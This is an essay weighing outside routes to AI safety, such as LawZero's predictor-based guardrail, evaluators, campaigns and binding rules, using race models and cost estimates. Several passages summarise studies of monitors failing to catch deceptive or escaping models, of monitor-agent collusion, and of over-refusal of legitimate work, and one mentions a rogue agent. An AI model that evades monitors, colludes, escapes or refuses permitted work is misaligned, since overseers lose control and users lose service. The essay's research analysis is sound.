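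Bengio does not expect LawZero to pay for larger systems out of its present funds. LawZero plans to build a convincing proof of concept and then persuade companies to fund them. Governments could pay instead, and Bengio would prefer a coalition of them to control the most advanced AI. If companies pay, the build route becomes very similar to the influence route, since LawZero would have to persuade the labs to adopt a method, as the inventors of DPO did. The proof of concept would still be worth having, but the few hundred million dollars spent on it should be counted as the cost of persuading others to spend billions.

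### Researchers may be scarcer than money

LawZero grew from 15 people in June 2025 to roughly 40 in July 2026, or about two a month. Patriquin reported that LawZero hoped to have 100 people within another year and eventually well over 300. Reaching 100 in a year would mean adding five a month. At an assumed $300,000 per person, 300 staff would cost $90 million a year and use up the Canadian and German money in under two and a half years, not counting compute.

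Organisations building safer AI systems may find it harder to hire engineers than to pay them. In his October letter, Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier labs, and said that organisations like LawZero lacked "time, and people like you". These organisations need people who have trained large models, most of whom work for companies that can pay them in valuable shares.

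Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the labs could afford to try a Scientist AI, but that competition made it hard for them to spare the people: "It's not even money; it's attention." Wiblin suggested that if a leading lab moved a fifth of its staff to the project and the project failed, the lab's main rival could get ahead. LawZero would therefore need some of the companies' best engineers as well as the money it hopes to attract from them.

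Evaluators such as METR want many of the same people as LawZero. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR in the summer of 2026, and explained the move in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Somebody who understands Anthropic's safety work well enough to criticise it would probably also be useful at LawZero, but can't do both jobs full-time. ControlAI competes much less for these engineers, because it mostly needs people who can explain a technical danger to a politician in half an hour.

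A few people, though, have to split their time between the two routes. Bengio divides almost all of his working time between the Scientist AI and policy, and nobody could easily replace him at either. Leahy can't direct ControlAI's American campaign and also give Conjecture the attention it had in 2023.

### Where the money could have gone instead

Private donors have the most freedom to choose between the routes. The $30 million that launched LawZero could have funded the hypothetical six-person evaluation team for more than twelve years.

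Governments that fund research can also choose between spreading the money across many teams and giving it to one. The Government of Canada (2025) joined Britain in funding an alignment project that offers researchers grants of up to C$1.8 million, along with compute that universities can't usually get. The C$300 million that Canada and Germany put into LawZero would pay for 166 of the largest grants. Most of those grants would probably produce nothing that a lab uses, but one good method could spread as DPO did. Funding one organisation with one main idea has some merit if the idea needs a large team and its own compute, as LawZero's does, because 166 small teams couldn't build it between them.

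LawZero is much less likely to have taken government money away from campaigners. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, defended the September commitment as an investment in the country's "sovereign AI capacity", which a campaign to ban superintelligence would do little to provide. Few ministers would want to pay a group to lobby their own parliament.

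## How capable a safer system has to be

A safer AI system costs much less to build if it can do its job while being weaker than the frontier models. A replacement for a frontier agent has to satisfy people who could use the frontier agent instead. A guardrail has to judge harm well enough to catch a more capable agent's mistakes and perhaps its deception.

A verification tool needs very little ability of its own, and it becomes more useful as models get better at writing proofs. This is partly why ARIA kept its tools when it decided that frontier models had overtaken the rest of its plan.

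### What a replacement has to match

Many customers don't need the most capable model. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open-weight and closed models can both complete tasks of under eight hours. The best closed models can also complete tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and open-weight models can do so about four months later. Open-weight models are also cheaper. One came within two points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a general benchmark index at 30% of the price. A safe assistant a few months behind the frontier could therefore still win customers who want to process invoices, especially if its steps were as reliable as Conjecture hopes.

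Customers who give agents long, difficult tasks with little supervision probably matter most for risk, and they have the most reason to want the best model. Nathan Lambert writes in the newsletter Interconnects that many people, Lambert included, still pay for the most intelligent model despite the progress of open ones. The best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so a replacement that stays four months behind won't be able to do the newest of these tasks.

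A safer system can also lose customers by refusing legitimate work. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a New York start-up, used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to analyse data while dealing with a rogue agent that used OpenAI technology. Hugging Face wanted help making an AI system safe. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US guardrails* (2026) describes fears that American models' limits on cybersecurity work would drive customers to Chinese rivals.

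### Do agents beat pure predictors?

Another objection to LawZero's Predictor is that systems that act will always outcompete systems that only answer questions. The independent writer Gwern argues this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where a "tool AI" does the calculation and people take the actions.

Gwern's first argument is economic. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination and would happily skip the driving. Having a person approve each action also slows the work. If approval takes half the time of a task, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the speed. A competitor that removes the person avoids this limit, and gains more by doing so as the AI improves.

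Gwern also thinks agents will be better at prediction, because acting helps them learn. Suppose a researcher wants to find the temperature at which a battery fails, somewhere in a range of 1,000 degrees. A system that chooses its own experiments can test the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat. Ten tests locate the answer to within a degree, since 2^10 is 1,024. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs about a thousand. For simple problems of this kind, choosing the examples can reduce the number needed to reach an error rate of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

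There is also a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time to benefit from exploring. Agents are also harder to build and can take much more compute to train. So the proof, which only compares the best possible systems, doesn't settle which system a developer with a fixed budget should build this year. But developers may not have a free choice. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents.

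Bengio replies that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in LawZero's design, whereas the usual worry is that a more capable system will pursue a wrong goal more effectively. The Predictor can help a harmful plan only by underestimating the plan's risk, and an underestimate makes the training score J worse. Making the Predictor more accurate should therefore also leave it less room to deceive. If a task needs an agent, auditable code around the Predictor can take the actions.

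This reply relies on the same assumptions as LawZero's safety argument, including that dangerous Predictors are rare among accurate ones. Bengio and colleagues add that the case for a Predictor being competitive needs separate assumptions about how well a real network can approximate those probabilities and learn what factual statements mean.

Gwern and Bengio could both be right, because Bengio's argument is about what a system does with the data it has, while much of Gwern's is about which system gets better data. An honest Predictor that has seen ten random battery tests will have much less useful information than an agent that chose its ten tests. LawZero could catch up by training on results that other people's agents publish, but the labs keep many of their results private. Bengio has largely conceded the economic argument by planning to build an agent on top of the Predictor. Neither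 argument rules out using a predictor as a guardrail, because a customer who needs a guardrail already has an agent to do the work.

### Is judging an action easier than producing it?

Checking work is sometimes much easier than doing it. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 100,160,063 would take a very long time by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute or two that they are 10,007 and 10,009 by multiplying them. A formal proof is also easier to check than to find, but most of what agents do, such as replying to a customer or changing a database, comes with no proof that it is harmless.

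*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge answers without such help. Fifteen models attempted more than 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. Most were good at recognising correct solutions but much worse at rejecting wrong ones from strong models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the more capable Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

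If a judge misses a larger share of a stronger model's errors, that can cancel much of the benefit of using the stronger model. Suppose the weaker model gets 30 problems in 100 wrong and the stronger one only 10 (these error rates are invented). The judge misses about 32% of the weaker model's errors and 83% of the stronger model's, so about ten wrong answers get through with the weaker model and eight with the stronger one.

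A more capable judge helped only some of the time. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving the problems were also better at judging answers. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o judged them little better than a model with 7 billion parameters did. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and their mistakes were not deliberate.

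For deception, the best-known measurements come from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to get past another that oversees it. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage wins about ten games for each loss. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability if it were done in steps, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one.

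| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two opposing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden culprit in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

These results aren't forecasts for a real guardrail, because the wargame was role play and people would have found many of the programming flaws obvious. The differences between games are more informative. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge, perhaps because each debater had an opponent to expose its errors. A guardrail might do better if a second model argued against each risky action, provided the two models really oppose each other.

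More recent experiments suggest other ways for a weaker overseer to compensate. *Interactive Monitoring* (2026) let monitors question agents as they worked, and measured misbehaviour was lower in all six pairings where the monitor was less capable than the agent, though the study didn't establish how much the capability gap mattered. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) gave weaker monitors hints from formal analysis, and they performed much better for little extra compute. So a guardrail may not have to match the agent's general ability if it has better information. The experiment with hints also suggests that verification tools like ARIA's could make a guardrail like LawZero's more effective.

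### How far behind an outside builder starts

Outsiders who can't afford to train a frontier model can start from an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the benchmark scores of the best open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A builder whose customers won't accept a Chinese model therefore starts about twice as far behind.

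The delay is also longer in cybersecurity, where a guardrail has to recognise attacks. Barry reported Epoch AI's finding in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* that October. The British government's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. By December the institute thought the gap had broadly held, according to its evaluation of Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026).

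The true gap may be larger. Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Public tests can also overstate how capable open-weight models are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. This fits LawZero's experience that many open-weight models score lower after a little fine-tuning.

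Epoch AI gives one idea of what such a delay means in practice. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average, which corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla translates the delay into task length. It estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, and that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind, so the ratio is

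2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The best closed model can therefore complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model. If the delay is 177 days, the ratio is about 2.1 at the same rate.

A guardrail lags further behind than the model it is built from. Suppose a builder takes an open-weight model that is three months behind, spends two months turning it into a guardrail, and replaces the guardrail every six months. The guardrail will be 5 to 11 months behind the agents it checks, and those agents will complete tasks 1.9 to 4 times as long as its underlying model can.

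A single release can also widen the gap suddenly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released at the start of September 2026, scored 166 on Epoch AI's index. By 11 November, Fable 5.2 had scored 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same newsletter. That gain of 8 points in about ten weeks is as large as the average difference between closed and open-weight models. A guardrail has to cover a new agent from its first day, when customers know least about how it behaves. The lab can use the new model as a monitor from that day, while an outsider without early access has to wait.

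Open-weight models might catch up with closed ones, but builders would be unwise to count on it. Mozilla found that open-weight models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla also observes that the capability gap resets with each release cycle.

### Measured alignment taxes

The clearest measurements of the alignment tax come from labs' own safeguards. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that classifiers meant to stop jailbreaks made its model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raised the compute needed to run it by 23.7%. In January 2026 it reported a new version that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added about 1% to the compute. Anthropic reduced the compute by having a lightweight classifier screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute.

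These classifiers screen conversations, but similar false-alarm rates would matter even more for an agent. If a guardrail wrongly blocked 0.38% of actions, about 53% of 200-action tasks would have at least one false alarm, compared with about 10% if it wrongly blocked 0.05%. A monitor in production therefore needs to be fast, cheap to run and unlikely to raise false alarms, as *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) points out.

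An outside guardrail therefore has to compete with safeguards that already impose very little tax on a lab. LawZero hasn't measured the tax of its guardrail, and Conjecture hasn't measured how much performance a customer would lose by switching to cognitive emulation. For a replacement built from an open-weight model, the tax would include the months of delay and any loss from the safety method, though the lower price of open-weight models would offset part of it.

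### An outside guardrail against a lab's own

Whether an outside guardrail is good enough depends on how it compares with the one the lab would otherwise use. The lab's has an advantage in principle. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) considers a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning, and proves that

loss of accuracy ≤ √(2ε)

The loss here is measured against the best possible monitor, and ε is how far the actual monitor's judgements differ from that monitor's. If ε is 0.02, the loss can be up to 20 percentage points. Part of ε comes from the monitor's errors in predicting how the agent turns its reasoning into actions. This part disappears if the monitor is a copy of the agent's own model, which labs can use but outsiders usually can't.

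But a copy may share the agent's unwanted goals, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists both capability and freedom from collusion among a monitor's requirements. LawZero is betting that an independent Predictor will gain more from having no goals than it loses by knowing less about the agent.

A third-party evaluator could test this by running the outside guardrail and the lab's own guardrail on the same actions by the lab's newest agent, with the same time for each check and the same rate of false alarms. In some tasks the agent would make damaging mistakes, and in others the evaluator would give it a secret harmful objective. The evaluator could then count each guardrail's misses separately for the two kinds of task.

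The evaluator would also need to know whether the two guardrails miss the same actions. Suppose that out of 100 harmful actions, the lab's guardrail catches 90 and the outside guardrail catches 80. If the outside guardrail catches eight of the ten that the lab's guardrail misses, using both leaves only two uncaught. If it catches only one of those ten, the lab has little reason to pay for it.

The evaluator should then repeat the test with the lab's next agent, letting the lab update its guardrail but leaving the outside one unchanged. If the outside guardrail still catches most of what the lab's guardrail misses, builders can be several months behind the lab and still make a useful one. If it doesn't, they will need early access to each new agent or a much faster way to update their guardrail.

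## Whether outside work gets adopted, and how much risk it then removes

An outside guardrail could beat a lab's own in every test and still remove no risk, because nobody has to install it. An estimate of what a project achieves therefore has to include its reach as well as its quality:

expected share of risk removed = chance it succeeds × chance it is ready in time × share of frontier AI it reaches × fraction of the risk it removes there

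"In time" means before the labs deploy the systems that the project would make safer. Dividing the result by the project's cost gives its leverage. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Succeeds | In time | Reach | Risk removed there | Expected share of risk removed | Cost | Per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement system | 20% | 30% | 10% | 80% | 0.48% | $500m | 0.001% |
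| Guardrail | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 1.2% | $100m | 0.012% |
| Method given to labs | 50% | 80% | 50% | 5% | 1.0% | $2m | 0.5% |
| Binding rule | 10% | 50% | 80% | 40% | 1.6% | $10m | 0.16% |

For the rule, success means that a legislature passes it with penalties strong enough to make labs obey.

The rule removes the most risk in total, but the method removes the most per dollar. The method's lead is so large that even a replacement certain to remove all the risk everywhere would fall short of it, at only 0.2% per million dollars. But a donor with $500 million can't buy the method 250 times and would run out of good methods to fund long before running out of money, so the total matters more for a donor that size.

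### Which assumptions change the order

The replacement goes from last to first in total risk removed if it reaches more than a third of frontier AI instead of a tenth. Making it safer barely helps, since even if it removed all the risk wherever people used it, the total risk removed would rise only to 0.6%.

The guardrail would rank above the rule if its reach passed 27%, which could happen if one more large lab adopted it. The method would also rank above the rule if it removed more than 8% of the risk where labs use it, instead of 5%, but nobody can currently measure a difference that small. The rule depends most on politics, and it would drop to third if its chance of success were 5% instead of 10%.

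Having less time lowers every project's chance of being ready. Suppose dangerous systems are only two years away, and that chance falls to 5% for the replacement, 20% for the guardrail, 60% for the method and 15% for the rule. The method then comes first at 0.75%, the guardrail and the rule tie at 0.48%, and the replacement falls to 0.08%.

Someone who thinks that small fixes won't hold against a very capable system would instead lower the estimate of how much risk the method removes where labs use it. If that is only 1%, the method comes last even though half of frontier AI uses it. Conjecture takes roughly this view of the labs' safety work.

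### What the product leaves out

Multiplying the four numbers assumes they are independent, which they rarely are. The replacement has a 20% chance of success and a 30% chance of being ready in time, so the table shows a 6% chance of both. But the project might succeed only if the research goes quickly, in which case it would also be ready in time. The chance of both could then be as high as 20%, which would raise the replacement's total to 1.6%, the same as the rule's.

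Reach and risk can also be related, because the first labs to install a guardrail will probably be the most careful. If they account for 20% of frontier AI but only 10% of the risk, the guardrail removes half as much risk as the table shows.

The table also credits outsiders with things the labs would have done anyway. If there is a 70% chance that the labs would have found an equally good method in time, the outsider's contribution falls from 1.0% to 0.3%, which is less than the replacement's. This correction would reduce the replacement's contribution much less, since labs are unlikely to abandon their own designs unprompted. As Redwood's work on AI control showed, tracing a method from a paper into a lab can't establish what the lab would have done without the paper.

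Finally, none of the four numbers can be negative, although outside work can make things worse. An honest estimate would subtract the expected harm.

### Why a lab may refuse a safety measure it believes in

Reach is the number outsiders control least, and economists and political scientists have modeled AI races in ways that bear on it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

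Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the difference matters only if the AI works. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

(ε/µ) × s × e = ε/n, so s = µ/(en)

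If µ is at least en, every team chooses total safety.

With five teams, full enmity and a µ (the importance of ability relative to cutting corners) of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Raising µ to 2 lowers that chance to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches where taking risks brings little reward, which is close to what builders are trying to do when they lower the alignment tax. With µ still at 1, merging the five teams into two would reduce the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%.

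Information can increase the danger. When two teams with full enmity and a µ of 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners. But *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a very hostile race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The earlier result therefore may not count against evaluators who publish what they learn inside a lab.

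The model assumes that there is a single race with one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. It also assumes that every team knows how dangerous its own shortcuts are. If labs underestimate the danger, they will choose less safety than the formula predicts.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager let each developer divide its compute between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

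safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how effective each kind of spending is. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is greater than α/β, a developer that doubles both kinds of spending makes its system less safe. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, doubling both kinds of spending cuts the odds of avoiding a disaster by 29%. If a method developed outside the labs lowered θ to 0.5, the same doubling would raise those odds by 19%.

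They also studied what happens when somebody subsidises one developer's compute. A large enough subsidy lets that developer get far enough ahead of its rivals to concentrate on safety. But subsidising a developer that was only somewhat more careful than its rivals often made a disaster more likely, so governments that fund a safer competitor could increase the risk. This wouldn't apply to LawZero's guardrail, which isn't in the race, but it might apply if LawZero later sold a rival to Claude on a modest budget.

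In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that more competitors generally mean more risk, but that a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris (2026), such a project could also encourage private firms to be more careful. Whether one more builder helps therefore depends on how careful and how well funded it is.

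### One lab or all of them

The most useful figures for comparing a lab's voluntary restraint with a binding rule come from Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, a lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard from its research by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Cumulative hazard is the monthly danger added up over the period when AI progress is fastest. N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3%. The threshold for adopting a rule that delayed every lab equally would be only 0.25%, because it would not change any lab's chance of winning.

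If an outside method delayed development by a month and reduced cumulative hazard by 2%, labs under a common rule would gain from adopting it. A lab racing its competitors would refuse it, even if it believed everything in the paper describing it.

These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe when labs race. If Gan instead assumes 25%, the racing threshold falls to 1.7%, and a lab would adopt the same method voluntarily. Gan also chose κ to reproduce an assumed racing speed, so the numbers illustrate the problem rather than measure it.

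In the 75% case, if one of the three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, its rivals slow down only partly. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, whereas a rule holding all three labs to that pace would reduce it to 6%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would. An outsider who persuades only Anthropic should expect a similarly partial benefit, which is worthwhile but far from a solution.

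The labs' leaders seem to understand this. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms that, when the danger is high enough, would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals do.

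Labs that are behind may be the hardest to persuade, so a safety method could reach only the leaders and miss the labs that most need it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states, in which a capable but trailing state is willing to cut corners on safety if the two are hostile enough. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were also more likely to choose unsafe development.

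### Labs may use safer technology to take more risks

Even a method that every lab adopts may remove less risk than its inventors expect, because labs with better safeguards may release more dangerous models, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains this with a model that Robert Trager and colleagues developed, in which a safety breakthrough lets firms get more performance for the same risk. Each firm can then use the breakthrough to outcompete its rivals, which can cancel the entire safety benefit.

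For example, suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing serious harm in a year, and a guardrail cuts that to 0.8%. If the lab responds by giving the agent access to twice as many systems, the risk might rise to 1.6%. With three times as many, it would be 2.4%, higher than before the guardrail was added.

A lab can offset a safety method by taking more risk only if it has performance left to gain. If it already pushes its models as far as it can, adopting the method lowers its risk. This is awkward for outsiders, because the careful labs most likely to adopt a safety method also have the most room to respond by taking more risk.

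The size of the effect is uncertain. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk possible in the model but very unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions. In one of Gan's calculations, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept their old pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across Gan's cases with more productive safety research, racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. That would justify reducing the fractions in the table by about a third, but not giving up on safety research.

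There is also an effect in the opposite direction. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can either race or keep pace with safety research, which advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Starting level with safety, the firms do at least as well by keeping pace as by racing if

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard summarises how dangerous racing is, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance together. If α − β is 20% a year and g is 0.2, the hazard has to be at least 16% a year. If outside research raises g to 0.6, 8% is enough. Faster safety research reduces the profit firms give up by waiting for safety, because the wait is shorter. But it can't guarantee restraint. Even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, at some levels of danger each firm will race if it expects the other to.

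### A working system as an argument for a stricter rule

The two routes can raise each other's chances. Suppose a working guardrail would raise the rule's chance of success from 10% to 20%, since lawmakers could see that labs are able to comply, and the rule would raise the guardrail's reach from 20% to 80% by requiring guardrails. With the other numbers unchanged, the rule's total rises from 1.6% to 1.92%, and the guardrail's from 1.2% to 1.56%. If the two projects remove different risks, together they remove about 3.5% instead of 2.8%.

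ARIA still counts on something like the first of these effects, which it calls "discursive impact", even though it has lost hope of a timely consensus on gatekeepers. Working systems with measured guarantees would change what engineers, governments and standards bodies think is achievable, and therefore what others attempt. ARIA also wants regulators to be able to accept a company's proof without redoing the work. The regulator would need good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system the company runs, and the company might need a way to share the proof without revealing trade secrets. ARIA is treating both as research problems.

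A demonstration is persuasive only if it resembles the systems a proposed rule would cover. A verified firewall shows that a law could demand verified firewalls, but it is little help to a legislator who wants to regulate a general-purpose assistant. Showing that a safety measure preserves usefulness may not be enough either. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests that how much usefulness a measure sacrifices is an important predictor of its political feasibility, but perhaps not the main one. A lab might oppose a guardrail, even if it sacrificed little usefulness, because the lab doesn't want outsiders to see its agents' work.

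Some laws set standards that rise with technical progress, without another vote. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". Its requirements for high-risk systems also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If an outsider invents a better test for deception and experts come to accept it, a lab that keeps using an older test could fall short of its duty. However, the clause on general-purpose models covers evaluation and doesn't oblige anyone to install the best guardrail available.

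The American Clean Air Act has a stronger version. In areas that fail to meet air-quality standards, a large new plant must at least match the strictest emission limit that similar plants have achieved in practice. One successful plant can therefore raise the standard for later ones. A similar clause for AI would make a working guardrail far more valuable, because a single deployment could oblige every lab to match it. It would also give labs a reason not to demonstrate anything safer than the law requires, so an outsider with no models of its own might be the best source of the first example.

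### Insurers and large buyers

A buyer can create demand for guardrails before any law requires them. Suppose a company's AI agents have a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss. Insurance priced at the expected loss would cost $1 million a year. If a guardrail cut the chance to 0.5%, the premium would fall to $250,000, and the company would save money as long as the guardrail cost less than $750,000 a year.

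Insurers aren't close to offering such a discount. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI at all, and a blanket refusal creates no demand for any particular safeguard. Insurers would create that demand by promising to insure only agents with an approved guardrail, but they would first need evidence that the guardrail reduces losses, which LawZero doesn't have yet.

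Patriquin also quotes Andrew Nathaniel Forde of KPMG Canada, who thinks the gap in trust is widening. Forde compares AI with a bridge, which people cross without hesitation because engineers sign off on the design and inspectors check it. If companies are holding back from AI because they don't trust it, they may pay for a safer system even when no law requires one.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, this kind of demand lowers θ. Their example is the self-driving car, which customers are unlikely to buy unless it is capable and safe. A government department could have the same effect by refusing to buy any agent without an independently tested guardrail, if its contracts were worth enough to the labs.

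Pressure from buyers and insurers works best for harms that buyers suffer themselves. An insurer can price lost customer data, but it can't pay out after a catastrophe that destroys it, so its premiums won't reflect that danger. Buyers also have no influence over models that a lab uses only internally. Laws are therefore still necessary for the risks that worry most alignment researchers.

### Does a promised fix give labs an excuse?

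A lab that expects LawZero to supply a guardrail in 2027 might feel more comfortable releasing a powerful agent in 2026. Politicians could point to the money they have given LawZero when asked why they haven't passed a stricter law. A promised guardrail is worse than a working one in this respect, because people may take more risk before there is a guardrail to reduce it.

One reply is that labs hardly need outside safety work as an excuse to race, since they were racing long before LawZero existed and have plenty of safety research of their own to cite. Outside evaluation can also give false comfort, for instance if the public hears that METR agreed the risk was low but not that METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities. Refusing to work on solutions would also leave regulators with nothing to require except a halt.

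This answers only part of the objection, the claim that outside work does more harm than good. Builders can reduce the danger by publishing what they have and haven't tested, and by saying that an unfinished guardrail is no reason to release a model. Regulators can make a release depend on measured performance, so that nobody gets credit for a product that is still a year away.

### Could a safer predictor speed up the labs?

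An honest Predictor would be useful for much more than safety. For example, a lab could use it to plan its next model, just as it could use ARIA's tools to train better programmers.

Acceleration leaves everyone else less time for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use models at each level of capability for safety research. In Gan's 75% case, a month saved through faster research adds about 0.083 to cumulative hazard. If the whole industry arrived a month earlier, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to about 77%. That increase is larger than the reduction expected from the guardrail in the table.

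But the labs spend far more than LawZero on the same goal. LawZero would need an unusually good idea to bring the frontier forward by a month, and the labs might have found that idea themselves. Redwood Research also notes that capability research can increase a developer's safety budget, because a developer with a more useful model can give up some of that usefulness for safety. That assumes the developer is reasonable, and the race models include several reasons why a lab under pressure might not use its gains that way.

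A better reply is that the effect on risk depends on whether safety gains more than capabilities do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety. If labs advance by 1 unit a month and safety research by 0.5, the gap grows by 0.5 a month. A Predictor that sped up the labs by 10% and safety research by 40% would slow that growth to 0.4 a month. If it sped up both by 20%, the gap would grow by 0.6 a month.

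LawZero can influence the outcome by choosing how to release its work. In Gan's model, a lab's chance of winning depends only on its lead over the others, so an advance that every lab receives at once gives none of them a reason to race harder. An exclusive deal with one company would give that company a lead. LawZero could also keep the Predictor's weights private and offer it only as a guardrail service. That would limit its use for capability research but make it harder for outsiders to check.

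## Whether builders and influencers stay independent

LawZero can turn down an exclusive deal with a lab only if it doesn't need that lab's money. METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion about a lab only if the lab permits it or METR can do without access to that lab. Independence is outside groups' main advantage over the labs' own safety teams, if they can keep it. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio went further and asked safety-minded staff to leave the labs.

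### Bengio's letter to lab researchers

Bengio concedes that people have real reasons to stay at a lab, because they know far more than the public about what happens inside it and have far more resources for changing it. He doesn't condemn them, because he spent years playing down the risks of his own research so that he could keep doing work he loved.

But Bengio thinks the labs' safety work does too little to slow the race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. Shareholders and competition constrain the chief executives, and each American company believes it must finish first because only it would use the technology morally. Bengio rejects this argument and the similar argument for beating China, since he thinks no company or country is prepared to build such systems safely. He doesn't expect governments to step in soon enough either.

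He asks staff to consider honestly whether they want to take part in this and says that those who truly put safety first should leave. He would like some of them to join organisations such as LawZero, so he isn't a neutral adviser.

### Why some safety researchers stay

People can stay at a lab without having much faith in the labs. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Hubinger wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best" but doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

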